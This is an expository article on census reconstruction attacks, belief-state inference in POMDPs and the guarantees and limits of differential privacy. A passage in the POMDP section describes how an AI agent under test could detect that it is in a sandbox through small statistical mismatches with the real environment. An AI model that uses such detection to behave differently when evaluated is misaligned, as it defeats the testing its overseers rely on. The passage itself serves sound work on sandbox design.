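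| File of named people | People matched | Confirmed | Precision | Precision when guessing the block's commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Census data | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |

### How much of this is guessing

The critics' best evidence is in the last column. An attacker who ignored the rebuilt records and assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would have done better than the reconstruction with commercial data, and almost as well with census data.

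The dispute began over earlier results. *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post about the dispute, gives the Bureau's worst-case estimate at the time as roughly 180 million confirmed re-identifications, or 58 per cent of the population. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that much of the apparent success was due to chance. They simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found that it did about as well as the Bureau's.

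Chance matches are common on large blocks. If there are 160 equally common combinations of sex and exact age, a random guess matches at least one resident of a 100-person block about 47 per cent of the time. Abowd and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let several guesses match the same resident, which inflates the score. The objection is fair, but even if each resident can match only one guess, 100 random guesses still produce about 37 matches in this example.

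Francis made a related criticism in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), using real 2010 census data. He got comparable results with ordinary statistical inference, the kind census data are meant to support, and called his method a "non-attack".

Abowd and colleagues agree that such inferences are not breaches of confidentiality. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never returned her form. A breach occurs when someone can learn something about her from the tables that they could not have learned without her answers. National averages are therefore misleading. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right for nine residents but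 wrong for the Asian resident.

They therefore looked separately at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. With the census file of names, the attack matched 2.42 million of these people and was correct for 2.30 million, a precision of 95.2 per cent. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5 per cent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20.2 per cent of the time. With commercial data, the attack matched far fewer of them, about 587,000, but its precision was almost the same.

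The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes inferring the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy. The whole group contains 3.4 million people, and the attack correctly identified about 68 per cent of them, which is its recall.

Muralidhar (2022) objected on different grounds in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, that each assigns different identities, and that the Bureau had reported only one. But the number of solutions is a poor measure of how much they differ. If a million blocks had two possible versions each and all other blocks had one, there would be 2 to the power 1,000,000 national reconstructions, yet every record on those other blocks would be the same in all of them. The calculation of how far solutions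 can differ resolves this objection for the 97 million people on blocks with a single solution, but only partly for everyone else.

Even when several solutions remain, an attacker can sometimes tell which records to trust. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* describes a randomised attack that ranks the rebuilt records by how likely they are to be in the real data. The attack did significantly better than baselines that used only knowledge of the population the data came from, so it was using information from the published statistics.

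The critics were right that the national figures did not show a breach, but the results for people who differ from their neighbours do show one. Those results cover only race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues say the same approach could expose same-sex marriages or adopted children, which are harder to guess, but they did not rebuild household relationships to test this.

### The 2026 ban on noise

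For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with random noise based on differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's precision on the most exposed group fell from about 95 per cent to 22 per cent, close to proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households would have left precision above 76 per cent.

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order declaring any use of "noise infusion" contrary to its policies. The order makes coarsening the preferred protection. North Carolina OSBM (2026) reports that the order permits suppression, the withholding of particular figures, only as a last resort. The order gave no reason for the ban, but officials have since said that noise erodes trust in statistics because the techniques are hard to explain. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS*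 (2026), the Bureau's leaders interpret the ban as also covering swapping, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method.

The Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, but some politicians wanted the change because they believed that noise had cost Republican states seats. Ruggles disputes the reconstruction results, but he told Talking Points Memo that abandoning differential privacy would have no political effect (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*).

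Plans for the 2030 census remain unsettled. In MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd says the Bureau will have to completely redesign its data for drawing voting districts, and that coarsening is certain to remove a great deal of detail. He expects most political mapmakers to find the result unusable. A later administration could revoke the order before the census. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) reports that the order has meanwhile delayed data from the American Community Survey, a large continuing survey, indefinitely. A notice on the Census Bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* page says the Bureau is still evaluating alternatives.

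Coarsening and suppression can protect people if the Bureau publishes much less. A modest reduction may look safe but fail to protect them. The fictional agency withheld its row for black males, for example, but anyone could recover it by subtraction. The Bureau could test draft tables by calculating how much the possible reconstructions differ, as it did for 2010. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that such checks may be computationally infeasible even for moderately small populations. The checks also cover only the tables that the Bureau includes, and an attacker may have other sources.

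## When a history of partial observations reveals the hidden state

The Census Bureau published its tables once, so attackers had only those tables to work with. A robot or monitoring program keeps receiving new observations and can often choose where to look next. A long series of observations can make a hidden fact almost certain even if each one reveals very little. In other cases, the fact stays as uncertain after a million observations as after the first.

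Researchers usually model such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition. The world is always in one of a set of states, but the agent cannot see which one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives percept o with probability ω(o | s′), where ω is the observation map. It also receives a reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible.

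A reasoner who knows p and ω can keep a belief state b, which gives each state its probability in light of the whole history. After action a and percept o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = ω(o | s′) × Σ p(s, a, s′) b(s) / Z, adding up over all states s

The sum is a prediction, made before the reasoner takes the new percept into account, that combines all the ways the world could have reached s′. Multiplying by ω(o | s′) gives more weight to the states that make the percept likely, and dividing by the total Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior. The reasoner can now forget the percept, because the belief state retains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state.

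### Fifty weak readings

Suppose a person is in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and does not move. A sensor names the right room 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the room it names by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If k of 50 readings are right, the odds in favour of the true room are

1.5^(k − (50 − k)) = 1.5^(2k − 50)

On average, 30 readings are right and 20 are wrong. The ten extra right readings give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the truth, although a single reading carries only 0.03 bits of information about the room.

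The wrong room still gets more readings in about 6 per cent of runs, and the two rooms tie in another 4 per cent. With 200 readings, the average lead is 40, the corresponding odds are about 11 million to 1, and the true room fails to lead in only about three runs in a thousand.

The gain disappears if the sensor keeps making the same error. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an installer wired the sensor the wrong way round. Any single reading is still right with probability 0.6, but all 50 readings indicate the same room, and the odds remain 1.5 to 1. A reasoner who assumed that the errors were independent would calculate odds of more than 600 million to 1 and would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. A designer could deliberately use repeated errors to hide the person's location, but anyone who once sees which room the person is in can work out how the sensor is wired and interpret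 every later reading correctly.

Movement also limits what the readings can show. Let q be the probability that the person changes rooms between two readings, and let x be the current odds for one of the rooms. If the next reading names that room, the new odds are

1.5 × (x(1 − q) + q) / (xq + 1 − q)

When q is above zero, even an endless run of readings that all name the same room cannot push the odds past a ceiling:

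| Chance of changing rooms between readings | Highest possible odds | Probability of the room named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | About 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

At 50 per cent the old readings are worthless, because the person's earlier location says nothing about the present one.

These ceilings apply to estimates of where the person is now. An estimate of where the person was an hour ago can also use the readings that came afterwards. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, call this kind of estimate a retrodictive belief. If the person changes rooms 10 per cent of the time, a long run of matching readings on both sides of a given moment raises the odds for that moment to about 15 to 1.

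When observations are coarse, movement sometimes reveals the hidden state. For example, a cleaner walks east through a row of eight rooms, one room a minute, starting from an unknown room in the western half. An accurate sensor reports only which half the cleaner is in, so at first four rooms are possible. When the report changes from west to east, the cleaner must be in the fifth room from the west, and the reasoner can then predict each later position. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar inference by a neural network trained in a simulated room. When a wall came into view, the network narrowed the agent's position to three neighbouring states, and it identified the right one after the agent moved further. If the starting point is known and the movements are fully predictable, a reasoner can track the position without a sensor.

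### States that no history can tell apart

Some hidden facts stay hidden however long the history is. Take two states s and s′, and suppose that every sequence of actions would produce every sequence of percepts with the same probability from either one:

P(o₁ … oₙ | s, a₁ … aₙ) = P(o₁ … oₙ | s′, a₁ … aₙ)

By Bayes' rule, nothing the agent does or observes from then on changes the odds between s and s′, and more computing power doesn't help. One example is a sealed safe that holds either gold or an equal weight of lead, provided that nobody will ever open it and the contents affect nothing outside.

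If a closed safe looks the same whatever it contains, seeing it doesn't change an agent's odds on the contents, but those odds need not be even. An agent that watched somebody put gold into the safe already knows what is inside. To rule out any knowledge of the contents, a designer has to consider what the agent observed before the safe was closed.

Rosas and colleagues use this kind of equivalence to simplify sandboxes, the simulated environments in which developers test an AI agent before releasing it. They define the agent's interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each possible sequence of actions. However intelligent the agent is, it can't distinguish two simulated worlds with the same interface. A tester can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the interface, such as places a robot can't reach or quantum effects it can't detect.

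One way to shrink a simulation is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they produce each outcome with the same probability and lead to each group of merged states with the same probability. Rosas and colleagues also describe a method that groups histories together when they give the same predictions for every future course of action. These groups form the smallest model that predicts the interface using only the past, and the beliefs of any optimal predictor can be reduced to it. They conclude that this model is the limit of what an agent can learn about an environment through the interface.

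That conclusion needs a qualification for privacy, because the model keeps only what helps to predict the future. If the safe never opens, the model groups a history in which the agent saw gold go in with one in which it saw lead go in. But an agent with a record of the first history still knows about the gold and could tell somebody.

The equivalence gives a tester a strong guarantee, because no agent can discover a fact that does not affect the simulation it is in. But an agent can notice a difference unless the simulation matches the real interface exactly. Suppose an agent knows that the real room sensor is right 60 per cent of the time, while the sandbox sensor is right 61 per cent of the time. If the agent can check each reading by opening the door, about 19,000 readings would typically give it odds of 58 to 1 that it is in the sandbox. Rosas and colleagues assume a perfect match and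 leave approximate ones to future work.

They also find that the simulations with the fewest states are hard for people to understand. Some interfaces can be generated with fewer states if the tester allows negative "probabilities". The outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, but the tester can no longer simulate a sequence of hidden states to see what led to a bad result.

### When recovery is affordable

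Keeping a belief state is usually easy. With 1,000 states, a straightforward update takes about a million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Exact updates become impractical when each state describes many things. A hundred people in eight rooms have 8¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so unless the people move independently, a reasoner has to approximate.

Two other tasks are much harder. One is planning, or choosing high-reward actions when p and ω are known. The other is learning p and ω from experience. Most of the theory identifies conditions on the percepts that make these tasks manageable.

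Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a condition called observability. Let b and b′ be any two beliefs, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities of the possible percepts under each. The condition is

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead to noticeably different percepts. For the 60 per cent sensor γ is 0.2, because shifting one percentage point of belief from one room to the other changes the chance of each reading by 0.2 points.

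Golowich and colleagues prove that under this condition the error in a reasoner's starting belief shrinks exponentially fast, on average, whatever the rules by which the world changes. A fairly short window of recent actions and percepts is then almost as informative as the full history, so their algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time. This grows roughly as n to the power log n, which is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than an exponential. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same property to learn an unknown process. If an agent's percepts are this informative, a designer who erases its old records will not hide the present state for long, though the erasure may hide what happened earlier.

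Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) study a closely related condition, called weakly revealing, in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* It requires that any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce percept probabilities that differ by at least some minimum margin. Their algorithm keeps every model of the world that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. In each episode, it picks the model with the highest achievable reward, follows the best plan for that model and adds the results to the data. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the amount of computation does not, because nobody knows an efficient way to search through the models.

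The conditions refer to mixtures because it is not enough for each pair of states to look different. Suppose a sensor reports either a person's wing or their floor, choosing at random each time. The four combinations of east or west wing and upper or lower floor all produce different percept probabilities. But somebody who is equally likely to be upstairs in the east wing or downstairs in the west wing produces the same percept probabilities as somebody who is equally likely to be upstairs in the west wing or downstairs in the east wing. If the person stays put, the readings soon reveal both wing and floor. If the person moves at random between the two places in a mixture before every reading, the readings never show which mixture is right. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take exponential time when every pair of states is distinguishable but some mixtures are not, assuming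 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems have no fast solution.

Both conditions require at least as many possible percepts as states, so coarse percepts cannot meet them. For example, a sensor that reports only one of two wings fails them when there are eight rooms. Liu and colleagues therefore extend their condition to several consecutive percepts, which can be enough when the state changes in an informative way, as it does with the cleaner.

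Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, cover coarse percepts more directly. They call a process ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single percept is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If at most m states can produce the same percept, choosing among them at random achieves 1/m, so the wing sensor gives ρ = 1/4. The chance that 16 such guesses are all wrong is about 1 per cent. The planner isn't told which guess was right, but it can track the possibilities compactly. Dobson and colleagues prove that for any fixed ρ it can find a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time.

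But a planner can act well without finding out the hidden fact. If somebody stays in one room of the east wing, later wing readings add nothing to the first, and the reasoner is left with four equally likely rooms. The process is still decodable, and planning in it is relatively easy.

### What the hardness results protect

The general results look much more discouraging for an agent. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that optimal planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, efficient algorithms probably cannot guarantee even a close-to-optimal plan in several versions of the problem.

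Learning can be just as hard. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* that for some processes with K actions and H steps, an agent needs a number of episodes proportional to K^H. Liu and colleagues describe a typical example that works like a combination lock. At each step, one action keeps the agent in a good state, and any other sends it permanently to a bad one. The two states look identical until the end, when only the good state gives a reward.

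If a keypad with a 12-digit code gives no feedback until the whole code is entered, an intruder may have to try up to a trillion codes. If it clicked after each correct digit, the intruder could find the digits one at a time in at most 120 tries. Even an unreliable click would help greatly, because the intruder could repeat each test, as with the 60 per cent sensor.

The planning results rely on similarly extreme cases. Golowich and colleagues point out that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, the agent receives no observations of the hidden state. Planning is hard there even though the agent knows exactly how the world works, because it must choose one course of action that does well across many possible states. Someone who only wants to learn a hidden fact does not have to solve that problem.

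So worst-case hardness gives very little protection in practice. It means that no efficient method works for every process, but the hidden state of the particular building or database a designer cares about may still be easy to reconstruct. Dobson and colleagues note that many problems that are hard in the worst case are solvable in practice because real cases have more structure. Liu and colleagues observe that systems have played poker and StarCraft very well despite hidden cards and units.

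Certain hidden processes are a partial exception. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that estimating how they work is as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem believed to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst one. A designer could build a process around such a problem, much as cryptographers build ciphers, but rounding a sensor's readings or deleting a column does not do this.

### Actions that probe the world

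What an agent can find out also depends on what it can do. Toro Icarte and colleagues use an example with three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, at random. The agent sees only the room it is in. If it stays beside the button, it continues to assign a probability of one half to each room. A single visit to the green room reveals where the cookie is, even if the room is empty, because the cookie must then be in the blue one. But if the agent presses the button again first, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random, so it can no longer find out where the first one was.

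The agent can tell the two cookie locations apart only because it can walk. If it couldn't walk, no history could distinguish them, even with the same sensor and cookie. A designer who wants to know what an agent could learn therefore has to list its possible actions as well as its percepts.

A hidden fact can be recoverable even when most actions reveal nothing about it. Liu and colleagues show that their results still apply if, at every stage, at least one short sequence of actions produces percepts that distinguish the states. Finding that sequence may take many episodes. They prove that for some processes, the number needed is at least proportional to A^(m−1), where A is the number of actions and m − 1 is the length of the sequence. With ten actions and a sequence of six, that is on the order of a million episodes, though an agent that has read the building's manual might need only one.

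Rewards can also reveal hidden facts. Liu and colleagues make the reward depend only on the percept, so that it cannot reveal anything more about the state. If developers instead train an agent with a score that depends on which room somebody is in, and the agent sees that score, it can learn about the room even if every sensor reading omits that information.

Limiting the number of attempts can be more effective than making each attempt less informative. Three tries at a random four-digit code succeed 3 times in 10,000, and better reasoning cannot improve those odds if the keypad gives no other feedback. Removing an action is safer still, but it may also make the agent useless. For example, an agent that cannot enter the green or blue room will never learn where the cookie is, but it also cannot fetch the cookie.

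## What differential privacy guarantees against any reasoner

A designer who publishes totals or rounded readings usually cannot tell what a reasoner already knows or will learn later. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people without making assumptions about that knowledge. It requires the release to be partly random and limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each possible output.

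### Neighbours and epsilon

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of this definition. Either the record has different contents in the two data sets, or one data set lacks the record. The paper uses the first version for the 2020 US census because the Census Bureau had already published the exact size of the population. The definitions and calculations below also use the first version.

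A mechanism M is a random observation map that takes a data set and produces an output. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Since the definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data. At ε = 0.1 changing one record can make an output at most 10.5 per cent more likely, and at ε = 1 at most 2.7 times as likely. The only randomness in the definition is the mechanism's own, so the guarantee holds however the data were generated.

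Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a disease, with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. It can add a random whole number that is 0 with probability 1/2, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/18 each, and so on, with each probability a third of the one before. Changing one patient's diagnosis moves the true count by one, which makes every possible output either three times as likely or a third as likely. The same noise would spoil the count for a clinic with five patients but hardly matter for one with thousands.

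### How far one output can move the odds

Let o be the output and k everything else the reasoner knows. By Bayes' rule,

P(D | o, k) / P(D′ | o, k) = [P(o | D) / P(o | D′)] × [P(D | k) / P(D′ | k)]

Differential privacy keeps the ratio of an output's probabilities under two neighbouring data sets between e^−ε and e^ε, so seeing the output can multiply or divide the odds between those data sets by at most e^ε. Side knowledge can make the odds before the release arbitrarily lopsided, but it does not change this limit, provided it does not include the noise itself.

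Randomised response is the simplest example. A survey asks people whether they have a stigmatised illness, and each of them privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore report the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from somebody who has the illness as from somebody who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3.

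| Probability of illness before the answer | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% |

A prior of 1 per cent gives odds of 1 to 99. A "yes" raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of 1/34. A reasoner who ends at 96.4 per cent is nearly certain, but had most of that certainty before the survey.

Researchers can still estimate how common the illness is. If a share p of people have it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 30 per cent of 10,000 people answer "yes", the estimate of p is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

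A reasoner who wants to learn about one person is usually unsure about other people's records too. Kifer and colleagues therefore compare the actual release with an imaginary one, in which the agency replaces the person's record with a random one, drawn according to what the reasoner would believe about that person after seeing everybody else's data. For any prior and any output, the probability that the reasoner gives to any particular record after the actual release is within a factor of e^ε of what it would have been after the imaginary one. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, prove a similar result, with a factor of e^(2ε), in which a fixed default record replaces the person's own.

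Both results compare the release with another release rather than with no release, so they do not count general inferences, such as guessing a resident's race from county totals, as breaches. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) notes that, without further assumptions, one cannot separate such inferences from what a person's own inclusion revealed.

### Why a stronger reasoner cannot exceed the limit

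Let A be anything that a reasoner does with the output, including running a model that nobody has built yet. If A has no other access to the data, the probability that it reaches a conclusion z is

P(A(M(D)) = z) = Σ P(A(o) = z) × P(M(D) = o), adding up over all outputs o

Replacing D with D′ changes each P(M(D) = o) by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the whole sum by at most the same factor. The probability of any conclusion drawn from the output therefore obeys the same limit. Researchers call this closure under post-processing. The data-processing inequality is similar but limits information on average, while this limit applies to every output and every person.

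Later discoveries do not weaken the limit either. A newly found hospital file changes the odds the reasoner starts from, but not how much the old release can shift them. A second release from the same data does weaken the limit, because its privacy loss adds to that of the first.

The protection also does not depend on keeping the method secret. The Census Bureau kept the details of its 2010 swapping confidential, including how many households it swapped, so statisticians could not correct for it. Open methods also make mistakes easier to find. Kifer and colleagues cite researchers who found errors of up to 15 per cent in older official statistics on men and women over 65 and blamed faults in the software meant to protect confidentiality.

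The random numbers must stay secret, however. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, point out that a developer might leave a fixed random seed in public code, which would let anyone regenerate the random numbers. Most software also draws its noise from a pseudorandom generator, so in practice the claim that computing power makes no difference holds only if nobody can predict the generator's output.

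### Why rounding and deleting give no such limit

A fixed rule, such as rounding to the nearest ten, fails the definition for every finite ε if it reveals anything about the records. Changing one record at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so if the rule gives different outputs for any two data sets of that size, it must also do so for some pair of neighbours. For that pair, the ratio of probabilities is infinite.

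A clinic might report only whether at least ten of its patients have a disease. A reasoner who knows every patient's diagnosis but one, and has counted nine cases, learns the last diagnosis from this coarse statement. Balle and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning. If training involves no randomness, an attacker with two candidates for the one unknown training example can train a model with each and see which matches the released model.

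Randomness alone does not guarantee privacy. If an agency publishes a random 1 per cent of its records, each person has a 99 per cent chance of being left out and a 1 per cent chance of having their full record published. Kifer and colleagues classify the second outcome as an infinite privacy loss.

Coarsening and redaction may still work well against a reasoner who knows little, but the designer has to judge what every likely reasoner knows. The reconstructions of census blocks show how easily an agency can misjudge this.

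### A small allowance for failure

Many mechanisms add noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is convenient but cannot meet the definition exactly. In its far tails, the ratio of probabilities grows without limit. Researchers therefore use a weaker version with a second parameter, δ:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

δ limits the probability of an output that would be impossible under the neighbouring data set. With Gaussian noise no output is impossible, so this kind of total exposure never happens. Kifer and colleagues explain that δ is not the probability that the odds change by more than a factor of e^ε, although people often read it that way.

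A mechanism that picks one person out of a million at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000,000, even though it always exposes somebody. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use this mechanism to show why a privacy definition based on mutual information would fail. Such a definition would rate the mechanism as highly private because, on average, it reveals only a millionth of the information in each person's record. They recommend keeping δ below about ε²/n for n people, and many practitioners choose a value far below 1/n.

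### A limit on every statistical test

The definition also limits any test that tries to tell which of two versions of a person's record went into the data. Let f be the test's false-alarm rate, the probability that it picks version B when version A is true. Let t be its detection rate, the probability that it picks B when B is true. Taking S to be all the outputs for which the test picks B, the definition with δ = 0 gives

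t ≤ e^ε × f

Applying it to the outputs for which the test picks A gives a second limit:

t ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − f)

When ε = 1, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can therefore detect version B at most 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a test that ignores the output and picks B at random with the same false-alarm rate. When ε = 4, the limit rises to 98 per cent, which gives almost no protection. Attacks that use genetic frequencies to detect whether someone took part in a medical study are tests of this kind, and noise calibrated to a small ε would defeat them however many positions in the genome the attacker checked.

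### From epsilon to the chance of reconstruction

A yes-or-no fact is the hardest thing to hide, because a blind guess is already right half the time. Somebody trying to reconstruct a long record has to recover much more. Balle and colleagues turn ε into a limit on that task. They assume an attacker who knows every record except one, knows exactly how the mechanism works and has a prior over the missing record. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of a successful reconstruction without seeing the output. If δ = 0, the chance after seeing it is at most

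κ × e^ε

To see why, suppose the mechanism had replaced the missing record with an unrelated one. The output would then contain no information about the missing record, so the attacker would succeed with probability at most κ. Restoring the true record can raise the probability of any outcome, including success, by a factor of at most e^ε.

An attacker can succeed by recovering only part of a record. If the record is a photograph of a car, the attacker may want only the licence plate. With four unknown digits there are 10,000 possibilities, so κ is 1/10,000. At ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6, so the attacker's chance of naming the right number is at most 0.55 per cent.

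When n candidates are equally likely before the release, the limit on the odds gives a slightly tighter bound. After the release, each candidate is still at least e^−ε times as probable as the most likely one, so the most likely candidate's probability is at most e^ε / (e^ε + n − 1).

| ε | Two candidates | Ten candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 0.03% |
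| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 9.9% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 68.8% |

The table shows how much protection at large ε depends on what the reasoner already knows. At ε = 4, the licence plate is safe from somebody who knows none of its digits. If a witness remembers three of them, ten candidates remain and the limit rises to 85.8 per cent. Balle and colleagues also prove that even a very large ε can protect a record made up of many numbers, as long as the attacker knows almost nothing about them. But an attacker can use a model trained on millions of photographs to predict much of what a photograph looks like, so a designer should be cautious about assuming that attackers know so little.

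These figures hold for any mechanism with the given ε, and a particular mechanism may protect people better. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) study the usual way of training a neural network with differential privacy. At each step, the software selects a random batch of training examples and computes how each would adjust the model. It shrinks any adjustment above a set size, sums all the adjustments and adds Gaussian noise to the total.

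Hayes and colleagues consider an attacker who sees the noisy total at every training step, knows all the training examples but one, and has ten equally likely candidates for that one. The attacker subtracts what the known examples contributed, calculates what each candidate would have contributed, and chooses the candidate that best fits the remainder. They trained for 100 steps with ε = 4 and δ = 1/100,000. When each example had a 1 per cent chance of entering each batch, they calculated that no attack could succeed more than about 20 per cent of the time, and their own attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. When that chance was 99 per cent, with the noise adjusted to keep ε the same, the limit was about 35 per cent and their attack reached 32 per cent.

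Blind guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and a limit based on ε alone would allow a success rate above 85 per cent. The attack came close to the calculated limits, so a better attack could improve on it only slightly. But the limits differ even though ε and δ are the same, so these parameters do not determine how well a trained model resists reconstruction.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) offers developers a more direct procedure, which calculates a lower bound for reconstruction from the noise level and batch-sampling rate of every training run on a data set. Developers can also start with a target and calculate how much noise they need to meet it.

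### What a large epsilon still guarantees

Organisations choose large values of ε because small ones make results less accurate. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier was right 61.9 per cent of the time at ε = 1, 89.1 per cent at ε = 10 and 93.9 per cent without any noise.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) finds that the ε companies use varies widely, and quotes a warning from the developers of differential privacy that large values allow "a form of privacy theatre". In randomised response, ε = ln 3 has an exact meaning that a survey could explain to its respondents, so the paper goes too far when it questions whether any ε above zero has a clear interpretation. At ε = 10, however, the odds of a yes-or-no fact can change by a factor of 22,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

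*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses a scale from Google researchers, who regard ε values up to 1 as strong protection and values up to 10 as a practical compromise. It rejects anything higher as too vulnerable. It also cites evidence that values of 7 or more can stop existing attacks that test whether somebody's record was in the training data. That evidence applies only to current attacks, while differential privacy is attractive because it also protects against future ones.

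The 2020 census shows that a large ε can make a release look less private than it is. Using a formula in Kifer and colleagues, the settings for the redistricting data give an ε of about 18, if one tolerates a one-in-ten-billion chance of exceeding it. That bound alone would allow the odds to change by a factor of 80 million. But the Bureau spread its noise over millions of figures, and an output that reveals a great deal about one person is very unlikely. Kifer and colleagues simulated the best possible test against this noise and found that it detects a changed record 74 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An attacker who knew everyone else's answers and had narrowed one person's record to two equally likely versions could pick the right one about 87 per cent of the time. This is weak protection against such a well-informed attacker, but much better than an ε of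 18 suggests. The protection is stronger when the two versions differ in only one respect, such as race.

Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that ε is hard to choose because privacy risks are hard to estimate in context, and that any rigorous method would face the same difficulty. On this view, rejecting differential privacy for that reason pushes decision-makers towards less safe methods. The argument is a persuasive defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify a particular ε, which still depends on how many possibilities a reasoner is likely to have left.

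Official guidance focuses on helping buyers check vendors' claims. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. Differential privacy cannot support that promise, because side knowledge alone may identify someone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which NIST published, arranges the factors to examine in a pyramid and describes common hazards in implementing the mathematics in software.

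Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a proposal for a standard privacy label, wanted organisations to disclose both ε and δ. A label also needs to state the unit of privacy, since the same ε is a much weaker guarantee when it covers one day of someone's records than when it covers all their records. For a trained model, Hayes and colleagues' results are a reason to also publish the noise level, the batch-sampling rate and the number of steps.

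## What differential privacy leaves open to inference

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a release, but not how much a reasoner can learn about that person. The reasoner can combine the release with side knowledge, and other people's records may reveal the same fact.

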